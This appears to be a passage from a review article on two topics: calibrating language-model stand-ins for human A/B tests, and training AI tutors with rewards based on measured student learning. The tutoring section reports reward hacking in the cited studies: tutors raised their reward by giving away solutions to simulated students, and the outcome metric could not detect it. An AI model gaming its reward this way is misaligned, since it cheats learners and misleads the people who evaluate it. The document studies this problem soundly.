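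In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify (2026) apply the idea to experiments in which a language model stands in for people. The model's answer is the surrogate, which should predict the person's response. They tested this on 417 Upworthy headline experiments in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't.

Real readers' click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for the questions. GPT-4o mini estimated each headline's click rate ten times, and the researchers averaged its answers. The averages predicted a drop of 0.045 points, 39% of the real effect. The researchers then used real click rates to learn how to correct the model's estimates, a step called calibration.

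| Method | Estimated effect, in percentage points | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers alone | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two methods can fit curved relationships. Persson and colleagues say that these methods close the gap, meaning that the remaining difference from the real effect could be due to chance. But the methods' best estimate still misses about a third of the effect, and both estimates are about twice as uncertain as the one from the model's answers alone. This greater uncertainty makes a remaining difference harder to detect.

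Averaging several answers helps because random variation in a single answer hides part of the effect. In a simple linear case, calibration recovers this share of the true effect:

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / K)

If signal and noise are equally large, one answer per headline recovers half of the effect and ten recover 91%. More answers don't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

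When human results are available for older treatments, researchers can test whether the calibrated predictions are right on average. In the Upworthy data, the linear method failed this test and the other two passed. A method that passes may still fail on a new kind of headline. Persson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which the estimate for a new treatment was off by 0.14 when the true effect was 0.72. This illustration is weak because the estimate for the old treatments was also off, by 0.12 on a true effect of 0.30.

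They also derive an upper limit on the error that can arise when the new data differ from the old. For a comparison between earlier and later headlines, the limit was 3.3. Click rates lie between 0 and 1, so this limit does not exclude any possible error. The actual error was very small.

Simulated experiments would help companies most when they are testing something new, but that is also when the assumptions are hardest to justify. Predicting a long-term result requires two sets of assumptions, one linking the model's answers to people's early behaviour and another linking that behaviour to the long-term result. Persson and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide whether to run a small pilot with real people by weighing its cost against the cost of releasing the wrong version.

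### Tutors rewarded for what students learn

Developers could use outcomes as the reward instead of predicting them. Tutoring suits this approach because a test can measure learning soon after a conversation. But most of the research measures the learning of simulated students.

*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) trained a tutor using predictions of whether a student's next reply would be correct and GPT-4o's ratings of the tutor's teaching. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) rewarded a tutor for a simulated student's success on the problem the two had discussed. The tutor could raise that reward by giving away the answer, so the researchers had to penalise this. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built a simulator of students with different abilities and misconceptions.

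Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to reward learning more directly. Their student was Llama 3.1 8B, whose mistakes were its own rather than acted. After a conversation about one mathematics problem, it attempted a similar problem 16 times with the tutor's words hidden, so it could use only what it had written itself. The reward for an improvement was

(success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

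When a student went from 8 correct attempts in 16 to 10, the tutor received a reward of 0.25. It received a penalty if it made a factual error or gave away the solution.

Without those two requirements, a small version of the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations instead of 31%. The student's measured gain was almost the same, at 0.23 instead of 0.25, so this measure alone was not enough to distinguish teaching from giving away the answer. Hiding the tutor's words removed the reward for giving away the answer but added no penalty, so the tutor kept doing it.

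Training also changed how the largest tutor taught. It asked students to justify their reasoning in 22% of its teaching moves, up from 9%, but stopped assigning independent work. Independent work may help students over many problems, but the reward covered only one. An automated judge preferred this tutor's replies to those of human teachers 89% of the time, but the study did not measure whether human students learned from it. Macina and colleagues note that their simulated student lacks the emotions, working memory and misconceptions of real learners.

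Gains in simulation may disappear with real students. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose among 20 teaching styles, using a language model's score for each conversation's quality. With simulated students, the system scored 0.694 and the existing tutor scored 0.647. In an A/B test with 359 Dutch high-school students, the system scored 0.565 and the existing tutor scored 0.569. Students went on to a practice exercise after 19.1% of conversations with the system's preferred styles and 19.6% with the existing tutor. A version that sometimes tried other styles reached 28.1%, but this difference could be due to chance.

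*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a much better measure of learning, an in-person exam without digital devices at the end of a five-month Python course. The researchers randomly chose which of the 770 students in Taipei received practice problems in a personalised order. But both groups had the same chatbot, so the experiment tested the order of the problems, not a chatbot trained on exam results.

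The flashcard study by some of the Planorama researchers came closer, because it used real students' learning speed to train the model that wrote the memory aids. Learning a word takes minutes, and the software can record it automatically. A developer who wanted to reward career advice the same way would have to wait months for each result and separate the effect of the advice from other influences.

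### How the methods compare

| Method | Data needed | Bias addressed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels given after simulated results | A simulator that can predict consequences | Approval of advice that only sounds good | Clear improvement among 200 people in an artificial shopping task |
| Changing the annotator's task | A defined goal and clear instructions | Annotators using a different rule from the one training assumes | Mostly small experiments with a simple game |
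| Prediction-powered inference | Many labels and a random sample of measured outcomes | Systematic error in an average or in the effect of a recorded feature | Mathematical proof, provided the sample is representative |
| Joint choice models | Stated and real choices with some features in common | Extra noise in stated choices, and differences the model includes | Established for travel choices, but dependent on assumptions about what the two sources share |
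| Surrogate index | Early measures, and older data that include late results | Judging a change before its results appear | Valid under surrogacy, which early data from a new treatment can't confirm |
| Training on measured learning | A test after each conversation | Rewarding replies that please people without teaching them | Mostly simulated students, with one small flashcard study of real ones |
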